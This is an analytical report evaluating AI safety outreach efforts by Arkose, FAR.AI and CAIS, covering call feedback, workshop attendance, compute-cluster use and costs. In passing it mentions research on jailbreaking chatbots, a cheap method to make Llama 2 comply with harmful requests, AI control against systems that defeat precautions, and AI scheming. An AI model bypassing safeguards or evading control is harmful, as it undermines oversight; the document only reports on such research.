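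The 12 people in the second row may matter more than the 53 in the first. At the midpoint of each range, the 12 would gain about 90 months in total and the 53 about 80. The three who reported a significant change of path could matter more still. Arkose explained that these three couldn't say how much sooner they would become involved, which is understandable, because they might otherwise never have become involved at all. The same difficulty affects any newcomer who filled in the form, since someone with no plan to work on AI safety has no start date to compare against.

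The headline result hardly changed over the next ten months. Arkose's *Operations Lead (Applications Closed)*, a job advertisement from autumn 2024, again gives 79%, now of 99 answers, although its three categories add up to 78%, possibly because of rounding. The figure was 77% after 115 answers and 78% at the end. The number of people reporting a significant change of path stayed at three while the answers rose from 86 to 115. The earlier rate implied only one more, so the lack of increase could easily be chance.

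The change of director made little difference either. Among 38 people who gave feedback on a call with Brook, 76% reported acceleration, compared with 79% for Gates. With so few answers, the true gap could be 15 points or more in either direction. The 2022 interviews had depended on one person, but these results suggest that Brook could hold calls that people rated about as highly, at least on a question to which most people answered yes.

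(Here, too, the totals disagree. Arkose credited Gates with 153 calls and Brook with 81, which makes 234, while reporting 223 calls overall. The 223 was probably a count of people, some of whom had more than one call. If 4% of them did, the gap is about the right size.)

In its closing announcement, Arkose wrote that 78% of the professionals it had spoken to said their first call had accelerated their involvement. According to a footnote, this was 78% of the 52% who gave feedback. Of the 311 professionals, then, about 162 gave feedback, and about 126 of those (41% of the 311) reported acceleration. About 36 gave feedback without reporting acceleration, and about 149 gave no feedback.

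The true share is between 41% and 88%, depending on what those 149 people would have said. It is probably nearer the middle than either end. People who got nothing from a call have less reason to fill in a form about it, but some enthusiastic people also don't answer email.

The closing announcement also makes the result sound firmer than it was. In 2024, Arkose said it had asked people how much they thought the call would change their involvement. The answers were predictions that people made straight after a friendly conversation.

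Another limitation is that the published results combine newcomers and referrals. Someone already applying for safety jobs can easily say that a good contact saved them a month. In principle, all 126 people who reported acceleration could have been among the roughly 184 who were not newcomers from email. That is very unlikely, but the totals don't rule it out, and readers can't tell from them how often a cold email led to a change.

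Arkose's six-month form asked people what they had done. By the time Arkose had spoken to 223 people, it had received 12 replies. Five of those who replied had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These are the outcomes Arkose existed to produce, and three out of 12 doing new research would be an excellent rate if the people who replied were typical.

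The people who answered Arkose's six-month survey probably weren't representative of everyone it had called. By then, roughly 100 people had had their call at least six months earlier, judging by Arkose's pace in its first months. If Arkose asked all of them, only about one in eight replied, and people with something to report are the most likely to reply. Gates got replies from 95% of participants after a similar interval in 2022, and 15% of those who replied had taken some new action. At the end, Arkose shared a chart of the six-month answers, but privacy concerns made it cautious about describing individual successes publicly.

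The same caution applied to failures. Arkose believed that few people had found a call "actively unhelpful", and offered to show potential funders examples. Any count of people put off by a call would miss the thousands who received an email, disliked it and never answered.

### What a call cost

In its 2025 appeal, Arkose asked for at least $200,000, which together with the money it still had would pay for another year and 300 to 800 more calls. The $200,000 alone comes to $250 to $667 per call, but the full cost would be higher because Arkose's existing money would also pay for part of those calls. If a year still cost $300,000, as Arkose had estimated earlier, the existing money would cover about $100,000 of it.

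The $250 per call also depends on Arkose making 800 calls, about four times its average yearly pace. In the earlier request, Arkose thought 800 was the most it could manage with a dedicated call specialist, and it wasn't sure it could find one. It estimated that the most it could usefully spend in a year of growth was $383,100. On that budget, each call would cost about $480 even if Arkose made all 800, well above $250.

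Other ways of working out the cost give higher numbers:

| Basis | Money | Calls or people | Cost of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 appeal, new money only, most calls | $200,000 | 800 | $250 |
| 2025 appeal, new money only, fewest calls | $200,000 | 300 | $667 |
| Arkose's own estimate for a year | $300,000 | 300 | $1,000 |
| Monthly running cost over the whole period | about $470,000 | 311 | about $1,500 |
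| Entire 2023 grant | $683,000 | 311 | about $2,200 |

Arkose based its figure of $1,000 per person on at least 300 calls a year, but it averaged about 200. At that rate, its running cost of $25,000 a month works out to about $1,500 per person.

The last row uses the grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), which Arkose expected to last until May or June 2025. The resulting $2,200 probably overstates the cost of calls, because the grant arrived months before the calls in these figures began and some of it may have been left at the end. It also paid for the website, the reading list and the database of researchers, which people could use without having a call. The most realistic figure is therefore probably between $1,500 and $2,200, or roughly $3,700 to $5,400 for each of the 126 people who reported acceleration. These estimates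 exclude the researchers' own time.

Very little of the money was spent on the calls themselves. Arkose spoke with 311 people over a year and a half, in calls averaging 37 minutes, which comes to about 190 hours. That is an average of four calls a week, whereas the 2024 job advertisement had described several a day. Most of the money went to finding people, following up and keeping the organization running, and much of that spending would have been the same if twice as many researchers had answered Arkose's emails.

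## FAR.AI's invitation-only workshops

Each Alignment Workshop brings together 80 to 300 people, chosen by FAR.AI, for a day or two of talks and conversations about AI safety. A guest can spend two days among specialists, compared with the roughly half hour with a generalist that Arkose offered researchers. Arkose emailed mostly people who knew little about AI risk, whereas most workshop speakers, and probably most attendees, already work on it.

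### Getting an invitation

Anyone may fill in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, but FAR.AI warns applicants not to expect a reply. Applicants say whether they currently do AI safety research and what most prevents them from doing more. FAR.AI strongly prefers that they link to a Google Scholar profile, which lists a researcher's papers and how often each has been cited. With applicants' permission, FAR.AI may share their details with partner organizations. FAR.AI mentions no fee on the form or in its descriptions of the workshops.

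In *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, FAR.AI also encourages policymakers and donors to apply, so the attendance figures include people who were not going to do research.

Each workshop from Vienna onward has had a program committee of two to five people. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, the committee for December 2025 included a research scientist at OpenAI and a Toronto professor who also works at Anthropic. FAR.AI doesn't explain how much these committees influence the guest list.

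FAR.AI doesn't publish acceptance rates either. *My First AI Safety Workshop* gives the only available estimate, which is that FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the applicants from the ERA fellowship, a Cambridge program for people entering AI safety. Its author, who attended the London workshop while an ERA fellow, knew of about four fellows who got in, which implies around 27 applied. The rate for professors is probably higher, since they have the publication records that FAR.AI asks about.

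### Two days in London

Guests in London used an app that listed everyone attending and let them book one-to-one meetings. The author received requests before the workshop began and had three or four meetings a day. Other meetings happened over coffee, at meals, or when someone joined a conversation. The author also heard many talks of about ten minutes and joined a discussion group on interpretability.

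The author's project concerned "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. It is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or just no longer appears in the model's output. The author asked many guests why researchers who look inside models mostly study activations, the signals that a particular input produces, rather than the model's fixed weights. Some had a firm preference, while others asked what exactly the author was trying to find out, which was more useful than an answer.

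Two people in separate meetings recommended the same third person, who had spent longer on the problem and criticized the project as though reviewing a paper. A researcher the author met over coffee suggested working together after the fellowship.

A match like this would be hard to get from a call, because Arkose's staff had to guess which of its advisors would be useful to a researcher. In London, two people who knew the subject each made the same match within two days. However, this is one person's account, written within weeks of the event, and the collaboration was only a possibility. The author had already joined a safety fellowship, so the workshop was helping someone who had decided to enter the field.

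The workshops vary in format. The Singapore workshop had more than 40 presentations in one day, according to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). The San Diego workshop included a panel of the leading funders of alignment research, which may have been the most useful session for professors who need to fund students. The Vienna workshop added an informal second day with more short talks and group sessions, and nearly 100 people stayed for it.

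Some workshops also held a much larger social event. Tan (2024), in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, reports 149 participants in New Orleans and more than 500 guests at the evening social. About 250 researchers came to an open social in Vienna. Researchers who weren't invited to the talks could therefore still meet some of the speakers, although an evening party is a poor place to discuss a research idea in depth.

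### What stays private

Everything at the recent workshops is off the record by default, including messages on the event app. But according to *London Alignment Workshop*, speakers in the main room may choose to go on the record, in which case the organizers tell the audience, and anyone may agree to let a journalist report a conversation. Journalists can attend but must wear press badges, and they can't record or take photographs unless the session is on the record or everyone present consents.

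FAR.AI then posts recordings of talks on YouTube. Professors who weren't invited can watch them and miss only the conversations, which were the most valuable part according to the London account.

Organizers recorded more of the discussion at the first workshop than at later ones. Ngo (2023) noted in *Alignment Workshop talks* that the recordings included the questions, interjections and debates. They let skeptics see how speakers respond to objections, which a recording of a prepared talk does not.

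### The series so far

Closed meetings on AI safety predate this series. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers at Asilomar, California. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, held its seventh annual workshop in 2023.

The first Alignment Workshop took place three months after ChatGPT's release. FAR.AI hosted the second and has run two a year since. The attendance figures below come from the organizers.

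| Date | Place | Attendance | Adjacent conference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 27–28, 2023 | San Francisco | 80 | None |
| December 10–11, 2023 | New Orleans | 149 | NeurIPS |
| July 21, 2024 | Vienna | 129 | ICML |
| October 24–25, 2024 | Santa Cruz (Bay Area) | 160 | None |
| April 23, 2025 | Singapore | Over 150 | ICLR |
| December 1–2, 2025 | San Diego | Over 300 | NeurIPS |
| March 2–3, 2026 | London | Over 200 | None |
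| July 6, 2026 | Seoul | Nearly 200 | ICML |
| April 24–25, 2027 | San Francisco | Planned | None announced |

These add up to nearly 1,400 attendances, over four times the number of people Arkose spoke to, but some guests came more than once and FAR.AI doesn't say how many. Annual attendance rose from 229 in 2023 to more than 450 in 2025, then fell to about 400 this year. Even the 300 people who attended in San Diego would have been about 1% of those registered for NeurIPS that week.

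The workshops evidently don't need a nearby conference to draw a large attendance. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) reports 160 people at an event with no large conference nearby, more than in New Orleans or Vienna, and London drew over 200. Many safety researchers live in the Bay Area and London. People who already consider alignment their field will travel for a workshop or live close by, whereas those with only a mild interest may not make a separate trip. Holding a workshop alongside a conference therefore matters more for attracting newcomers than for total attendance. FAR.AI's calendar, *Events*, lists no Alignment Workshop alongside this month's NeurIPS in Sydney, and there was none alongside NeurIPS in 2024 either.

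Two of the eight workshops took place in Asia, where Arkose held few calls. The program committee for the Seoul workshop consisted of one professor from KAIST in South Korea and one from Fudan University in China, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*.

### The cost of New Orleans

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop, or about $1,117 for each of the 149 participants. This is less than the $1,500 to $2,200 that Arkose probably spent per person, but the workshop may have had other funders, and the figure may leave out some of FAR.AI's staff time. Many guests were also in town for NeurIPS anyway, so their employers had often paid for the flight. But part of the grant may have paid for a party for several hundred extra people.

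The comparison changes if the aim is to reach people new to the subject. At least 127 of Arkose's 311 people were newcomers, so it spent at most about $3,700 to $5,400 on each. The New Orleans workshop would have needed 31 to 45 newcomers among its 149 participants (roughly 21% to 30%) to match that. That seems achievable for a workshop in 2023, but nobody has published the actual number.

### Who is new?

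At first, the series included researchers from outside AI safety. Ngo described the guests at the first workshop as 80 of the world's leading machine learning researchers. Seven people who had already thought hard about AI safety gave the main talks. The 19 short talks came from a broader group, including Percy Liang, a language-model researcher at Stanford, and Scott Aaronson, a theorist who worked mainly on quantum computing.

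Aleksander Madry of MIT also spoke there, about tracing a model's behavior to its training data. Ten months later in New Orleans, he spoke about OpenAI's preparedness work, which deals with catastrophic risks. The earlier workshop may have played no part in this change of subject, since OpenAI was recruiting and AI was in the news every day. Yoshua Bengio, who has given the keynote at three of the workshops, is the best-known academic to have changed his mind about AI risk. According to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, he did so after the release of ChatGPT and the rapid advances that followed.

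The purpose had already broadened by the New Orleans workshop. FAR.AI still wanted machine learning researchers to learn about safety and find collaborators, but Tan describes the central focus as uniting "the global AI alignment community". The session list in *New Orleans Alignment Workshop* names 35 speakers, eight of whom had also spoken in San Francisco.

More recent speaker lists include many new names. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) names 34 speakers, 25 of whom don't appear in the programs of earlier Alignment Workshops. But some of these speakers were not new to the field. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the 25, has worked on alignment for years, and others came from the UK AI Security Institute, the European Union's AI Office and nonprofits dedicated to studying AI risk. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, has spoken at every workshop since the first.

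A few speakers do look like the established outsiders Arkose hoped to find. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University spoke in London, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech spoke in San Diego, and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich spoke in Seoul. All three made their reputations in other areas of machine learning or computer science, and each spoke on a subject close to their usual research. It is unclear from a list of talks whether this is how a professor starts to work on safety or the relabeling that Hobbhahn noticed among academics.

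Speakers are also a biased sample, because organizers ask experts to teach. They made up about a sixth of the attendees in London. It seems doubtful that the rest were mostly newcomers, since FAR.AI turned away most applicants from a fellowship for people entering the field.

FAR.AI could answer the question, since it asks every applicant whether they currently do safety research. The praise it quotes also suggests that the workshop gathers people already in the field. Anca Dragan, who calls it "my go-to event in alignment", directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

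The workshops and the one-to-one conversations also involved some of the same people. David Duvenaud, whom Gates interviewed in 2022, spoke at the Bay Area workshop in 2024. Two of the researchers who praised Gates or Arkose on Arkose's home page, Brad Knox and Christian Schroeder de Witt, spoke in New Orleans, and Knox later served on the Vienna committee. According to Arkose, Gates became Head of Community at FAR.AI. If Knox now does more safety research, Gates, Arkose and FAR.AI could each reasonably count him as a success, and adding their counts together would include him more than once.

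### Researchers at AI companies

Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organized the first workshop. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the opening remarks. Company researchers who might have deleted an email from an unknown nonprofit could see that senior people at their own company took the event seriously.

Outsiders have a harder time, and how the companies work suggests several likely reasons. Most of what Arkose could offer a professor, such as grants, computing power and the prospect of publishing, is worth little to someone with a large salary and a company cluster. Employees can't discuss unreleased models with a stranger. They are also less free than professors to change topics, because a manager sets their priorities. If they become interested in safety, the company's own safety team can tell them more about its current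 systems than an outside caller could.

Access to models adds to the imbalance. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced systems. Some company employees say they have little more access than academics, but the belief that industry has better access is enough to make outside advice seem less relevant.

FAR.AI doesn't publish a breakdown of guests by employer, so the speaker lists are again the best available guide. The table counts speakers who worked for companies that build large AI models.

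| Workshop | Named speakers | From such companies | Employers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Diego, December 2025 | 37 | 10 | OpenAI (5), Google DeepMind (3), Anthropic (1), Meta (1) |
| London, March 2026 | 34 | 8 | Google DeepMind (8) |
| Seoul, July 2026 | 28 | 2 | OpenAI (1), Alibaba (1) |

The San Diego names come from *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), and most of the Seoul names from *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Location clearly matters, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and San Diego is a short flight from the Californian companies. A very rough estimate is that about 80 company staff attended in San Diego, assuming they made up the same share of the audience as of the speakers.

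The kind of company researcher who speaks at the workshops also seems to have changed. The speakers in New Orleans included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, both of whom had spent much of their careers making AI more capable. In San Diego, most of the company speakers worked on safety, oversight or security. Academics can learn from them which problems the companies can't solve, but this isn't outreach to the people building the systems. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI and spoke in both Singapore and Seoul, is an exception.

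Other organizations hold events aimed at company staff. For *Unsupervised Learning 2.0 @ Constellation*, Dunn, Berezhnoi and Sleight invited researchers from the leading AI companies and a few independent organizations to spend a day in Berkeley catching up on safety research. Every session was optional, and the hosts left plenty of time for meetings between people with similar projects. This format suits busy people who already have some interest in the subject, but those who think it is a waste of time are unlikely to give up a day for it.

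### Specialized workshops

FAR.AI also runs meetings on single topics, which it describes in *Deep dives into trustworthy & secure AI* as a way to make concrete research progress. A meeting in Berkeley in April 2024 brought together scientists who had separately arrived at similar ideas about mathematical safety guarantees, and they wrote a joint position paper. Two conferences, in London in 2025 and Berkeley in 2026, were about AI control, the study of how to stay safe even if an AI system tries to defeat the precautions. Other meetings have been for policymakers or journalists.

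The May 2026 workshop on verifying AI development, run with CAIS, covered how an outsider could check a company's claims about its AI without seeing the company's secrets. For instance, an auditor might want proof that the model now serving customers is the one that passed its safety tests. Possible methods include chips that certify what software they are running, cryptographic proofs, repeating a sample of the computations, and measuring a data center's power use.

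Most people who know how to do these things aren't machine learning researchers, so FAR.AI and CAIS held the workshop alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists speakers from cryptography, hardware security and formal verification (using mathematical proof to show that software works as intended). More than 100 researchers and engineers came.

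The verification workshop is a more promising way to approach security specialists than Arkose's emails. A cryptographer doesn't have to believe that AI could cause human extinction to find the problem interesting, and already has the skills to work on it. Because the organizers set the problem, it's also harder for researchers to pass off old work as safety research. The drawback is that someone may solve the problem without coming to care about the danger, then leave for a more interesting one.

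According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organizers also offered quick research grants with a deadline of June 8, three weeks after the event. The deadline gives newly interested researchers a reason to act before their interest fades, and the organizers get a record of who applied. The number of resulting projects would be better evidence of the workshop's effect than any feedback form.

The meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on September 28, 2026, is the closest FAR.AI has come to Arkose's original purpose. FAR.AI planned it with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a local group that supports safety research. It was meant for professors, postdocs and PhD students from Harvard, MIT and other universities. In *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, written before the event, FAR.AI said it wanted more involvement from "mainstream academic researchers" and would introduce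 them to specific open problems. It also hoped to attract economists and political scientists.

Guests don't have to go to a conference, because the event is near their offices, and the small discussion groups let them ask basic questions. The event also suggests that FAR.AI saw a need that the main series wasn't meeting.

### The argument over closed lists

The verification and Cambridge workshops used the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. An engineer from an AI company may be more willing to admit to a problem in front of rivals, or a government scientist to criticize a policy, if nobody will repeat it with their name attached.

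Limiting workshops to invited guests makes a privacy rule easier to enforce, although organizers could ask any crowd to follow one. FAR.AI can bar someone who breaks the rule from future events, and that is a real penalty only if places are scarce.

Selection also makes the meetings more useful. A guest has time for perhaps eight half-hour meetings with the 200 people on the app, so most of those people need to be worth meeting. The London account suggests that selectivity made senior people more willing to talk to a newcomer, because everyone assumed the newcomer had earned a place.

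The objection is that people already in the field decide who else can take part. Asking for a publication record favors those who have had time to build one. Applicants who get no reply don't learn whether they were unsuitable or unlucky. Being left out does more harm in AI safety than in most subjects, because the field moves quickly and, as Transformer reports, many safety researchers are reluctant to spend time writing papers. If ideas spread through conversation first, people outside the room learn of them late. As a small example, FAR.AI published its account of the workshop on May 31, so anyone who first learned of the verification grants there had eight days to apply.

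Closed invitation lists may also filter out disagreement. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. If the 34 speakers in London had matched that sample, about 15 would have held this view, but none of the talks, as FAR.AI summarizes them, argues for it. Some talks were critical in other ways, though. Christopher Summerfield, of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, argued that research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, may rest on circular methods. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's talk at the first workshop, "More intelligent agents behave less coherently", challenged the idea that a very capable AI would single-mindedly pursue one wrong goal.

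AI researchers are divided about catastrophic risk. An alignment workshop has no duty to represent those who think alignment is unimportant, but if the aim is to win over established researchers, the ones who disagree are the ones to invite. Hearing the best replies to their objections might persuade them more than another talk on interpretability.

There is a strong case for selecting who joins the conversations, but a weak one for keeping secret who attends. In *7th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, CHAI told guests at its 2023 workshop that they could say whom they had met, but should not attribute what they had heard without permission. FAR.AI could at least publish how many guests came from universities, companies and governments, and how many were new to safety research, without revealing what anyone said.

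## The Center for AI Safety's work with academics

Much of CAIS's work with academics involves offering them resources they already need, such as computing power, on condition that they use these for AI safety. CAIS influences their research by deciding which topics qualify.

### How the compute cluster works

CAIS opened its computing cluster in February 2023 and lets approved researchers use it for free. The cluster has 256 Nvidia A100 chips in Oracle's data centers, connected by a network fast enough for many chips to work on one model. Steven Basart, then research and development lead at CAIS, explained the reasoning in *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* (2024), a case study by WEKA, which supplies the cluster's storage software. He said safety experiments had become too expensive for most labs, and he thought sharing one cluster made more sense than having each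 researcher spend millions.

The cluster is far too small to train a leading model, but researchers can use it to retrain smaller open models or look for ways around their safeguards. Much academic safety research consists of experiments like these.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, anyone could apply to use the cluster at first, but CAIS intended the places mainly for professors because capacity was limited. An admitted professor can bring a whole group. In November 2023, about 200 users were working on 63 projects, or roughly three people per project.

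The project must concern the safety of machine learning. CAIS refers applicants to its online course and to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and others, but applicants whose topic appears in neither can still argue that it matters for safety. The criteria are broad. The paper includes the use of machine learning for cyberdefense as safety research, and the imaginary professor who studies misleading images would qualify under robustness without changing their research.

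Successful applicants get time on the chips, shared storage and help from a dedicated support team. They submit jobs to a queue, and scheduling software assigns each job to free chips. Someone in reinforcement learning might run dozens of small simulations at once, each on its own chip, while a language-model experiment may need many chips together. The team also has to stop users from disrupting each other's work. One user unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of artificial training data, and CAIS later set storage limits. Few university labs have the staff to run such a system themselves.

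In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced 27 research projects with computing support from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). By September 2025, CAIS had narrowed access and was accepting new outside applicants only if they already had a Schmidt Sciences grant for AI safety research.

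This probably improves the average project, because someone has already judged the proposal worth funding. It also makes the cluster less effective at attracting newcomers, who must now win a safety grant before they can use it. The Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* describes two of the projects, and Li's work on the trustworthiness of GPT models had already used the cluster. But the Schmidt program also chose Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI and seems an unlikely guest at an alignment workshop.

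CAIS has also tried to influence the grants that academics apply for anyway. In 2023, it helped start and advised a $20 million fund for AI safety research at the US National Science Foundation. Professors can apply to the fund without having heard of CAIS, so CAIS's contribution is hard to measure, but the fund may well have redirected more research than conversations with professors have.

### Users, papers and a survey

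The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a newsletter reviewing its year, reports that CAIS had admitted about 200 users by November 2023 and that they had produced 32 papers. The following year's review, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), gives totals of about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them new. Papers more than tripled while users rose by three quarters, as one would expect when research takes months to write up. Other researchers had cited the papers over 4,000 times, an average of about 37 each, though a few famous papers probably account for many of those citations.

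WEKA reports more dramatic growth, from 30 to more than 200 active researchers, but its figures are less reliable. The 30 was the average number using the cluster at any given time, while the 200 closely matches CAIS's count of everyone it had admitted. If 200 people had been active at once, they would have had little more than one chip each.

The latest available totals are from December 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *Work overview* still listed the cluster as a project in November 2026.

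CAIS surveyed the cluster's users in 2023. Of the labs that responded, 70% said their project would not have been possible "in its current scope" without the cluster, and the other 30% said it significantly accelerated their progress. CAIS didn't say how many labs responded.

The phrase "in its current scope" is also broad. A lab that would have tested three models instead of ten without the cluster could truthfully choose that answer, even though it would have written much the same paper. Labs that depend on free computing also have an obvious reason to tell the provider how much it helps. The survey is decent evidence that the cluster made projects larger or faster, but weak evidence that they would not have existed without it.

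The computing is also expensive. Running 256 chips for a year takes about 2.2 million chip-hours, worth about $3.4 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 per chip-hour. That is roughly eleven times Arkose's estimate of its own yearly budget. If the cluster ran at full size throughout 2024, the computing for that year's 77 papers was worth about $44,000 per paper. That expense is easier to justify for research that would not have happened otherwise.

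### Who used it, and would they have written the papers anyway?

Some of the people attracted by free computing will already be safety researchers, and others will mainly want the computing for a project that they can describe as safety. Basart hoped that CAIS's work would bring more people into AI safety or lead to more safety research. The cluster can lead to more safety research without bringing in new people, and CAIS has not published how many users were new to the subject.

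The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists 52 supported papers with named authors, and at least 19 of them, more than a third, involved people already familiar with AI safety. Hendrycks is an author of eight, and CAIS counts a ninth, on bypassing chatbots' safeguards, as its own research. Another ten have at least one author among Owain Evans, Stephen Casper, David Krueger, Neel Nanda and Jeffrey Ladish, who all already worked on AI safety. The true share is probably higher, since the other 33 include work by people like Anca Dragan, who now leads safety research at Google DeepMind.

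Other papers on the list are about ordinary computer security. One proposes ways to detect Android malware, and another provides data for finding flaws in software. Both come from the research group of David Wagner, a security professor at Berkeley. They fit the 2021 definition of safety but have little to do with harm from advanced AI.

Wagner's group later worked with Hendrycks on whether language models follow rules, which is much closer to what CAIS cares about. The method may have worked as intended, with the group coming to use the chips and gradually moving toward problems CAIS considers important. But Wagner had studied ways to fool neural networks for years before the cluster existed, and a large part of the field was turning to language models in 2023. This one case can't show whether access to the cluster changed the group's research.

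Some of the research probably did not need a free cluster. One project showed that almost anyone could afford to make Meta's Llama 2 model comply with nearly all harmful requests, since doing so cost only a few hundred dollars. However, working out the method may have taken many expensive failures.

CAIS's own research suggests another problem with choosing projects by topic. In a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", its researchers found that scores on most language-model benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, are closely correlated with a model's general ability. A lab could therefore work on an approved topic and report steady progress that would have happened anyway as models improved.

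Comparing the labs that got access with those that didn't would be a better test than a user survey. CAIS had fewer places than it wanted, so it presumably has applications from professors it had no room for. It could check whether those professors published the research they had proposed. If most of them did, the cluster mainly saved its users time and money.

### A law workshop and a chip workshop

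CAIS has also organized small closed meetings for academics outside machine learning. In August 2023, it hosted 20 legal academics, policy researchers and policymakers in San Francisco for a three-day workshop. Afterwards, everyone who answered its survey said they had more research ideas, and 91% found the workshop very useful for meeting collaborators. With only 20 participants, 91% almost certainly means ten of 11 respondents, so about half did not answer.

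In March 2024, eight of the legal scholars published a research agenda, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024). It lists more than 60 questions, from tax to the laws of war. One is whether a government that shut down a dangerous model in an emergency would be "taking" property, for which US law requires compensation. Another is whether rival companies could agree to pause development without breaking antitrust law.

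The agenda also announced the Center for Law & AI Risk, a new organization where scholars could discuss each other's drafts, and an offer of computing power from CAIS for legal researchers who needed it. The group also planned a symposium at a leading law review. Hendrycks supported this plan in *Funding a consortium of legal scholars and academics doing AI safety*, a proposal on Manifund, a website where selected people recommend grants. He argued that a symposium would greatly increase the subject's prestige among legal academics. Manifund couldn't pay because it had run out of money for such grants.

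Lawyers could contribute without learning machine learning. Arbel and colleagues describe alignment as a version of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your interests instead of their own. Contracts and company law have dealt with this problem for centuries. The approach is similar to Hobbhahn's advice to suggest topics close to what people already do. But the questions were new to most legal scholarship, so it would have been hard to pass off an old paper as an answer.

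The second meeting, on August 15, 2024, was about compute governance, which means monitoring or controlling AI development through the chips it requires. Fourteen of the 20 participants were professors who specialize in the security of computing hardware, a skill that AI safety lacked. The meeting brought together almost as many professors as Gates interviewed in 2022.

CAIS promised a white paper for early 2025. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, May 2025) is almost certainly that paper. It came out of an August 2024 workshop on the same subject, and six of its ten authors are academic hardware-security researchers. The work also had a ten-minute slot at ICML in July 2025.

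One idea in the report is a chip that can prove where it is, which would help governments find out whether someone had smuggled it abroad. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 300 kilometers away.

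The weakness is that the chip's owner has physical control of it and might extract the key and send replies from somewhere else. One possible defense is to derive the key from precise measurements of the chip's casing, so that opening the casing changes the measurements and destroys the key. Vincent Immler, one of the report's authors, had published work on such a casing in 2018 and could now apply that expertise to AI governance.

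O'Gara and colleagues also warn that governments could use such chips for surveillance. They cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which gave US agencies a way to listen to private calls and failed partly because of public opposition.

These two workshops are better evidence that CAIS steered academics' research than the cluster's list of papers is. A hardware-security professor would probably not have written about licenses for AI chips without an invitation, while a safety researcher with a half-finished project would probably have found computing somewhere. But both workshops mainly produced lists of questions, and CAIS has not reported whether the professors went on to answer them, which matters more. Its 2026 verification workshop with FAR.AI did at least return to some of the same problems.

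### Socials and a workshop for papers

CAIS's open events reach more people and require less commitment. It helped organize evening socials on machine learning safety at ICML and NeurIPS in 2023, and each drew about 300 researchers. In 2024, the socials were at ICML and ICLR and drew just over 200 people in total. The drop may be because ICLR is much smaller than NeurIPS and safety researchers had more events to choose from, rather than because interest fell. A social is an easy way for a curious student to meet people in the field, but nobody has followed up those who came.

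In December 2024, CAIS also ran a NeurIPS workshop on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The workshop accepted 34 of 51 papers, or two thirds, whereas the main conference accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2025. Workshop papers count for less in an academic career, but they give PhD students an achievable first publication on safety and a reason to start writing it.

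### Fellowships outside computer science

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months to study AI safety and write about it. Visiting speakers included Shelly Kagan of Yale and Peter Railton of Michigan, according to the center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*.

The fellows had written 21 papers by the end of that year, and the total has since passed 25. One fellow edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* with Hendrycks. It received more than 30 submissions, presumably most of them from people outside the fellowship. A special issue works rather like the cluster, because it offers academics a publication if they write on the chosen subject.

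CAIS chose the fellows' subject but evidently not their conclusions. J. Dmitri Gallow questioned instrumental convergence, the idea behind the shutdown argument that Gates put to researchers. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argued that AI agents built on language models reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. None of the talks at the London workshop went as far. Paying skeptical academics to examine an argument for months may engage them better than trying to persuade them in half an hour, even if some remain skeptical.

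The philosophy fellowship was also expensive. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,433,000, according to *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023), a notice from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants. That is about $119,000 per fellow, or up to $57,000 per paper, although some of the money went to a robustness workshop and competition prizes. At least one fellow had probably begun the research before the program started, since CAIS dates that fellow's draft to February 20, 2023, at most seven weeks into the program.

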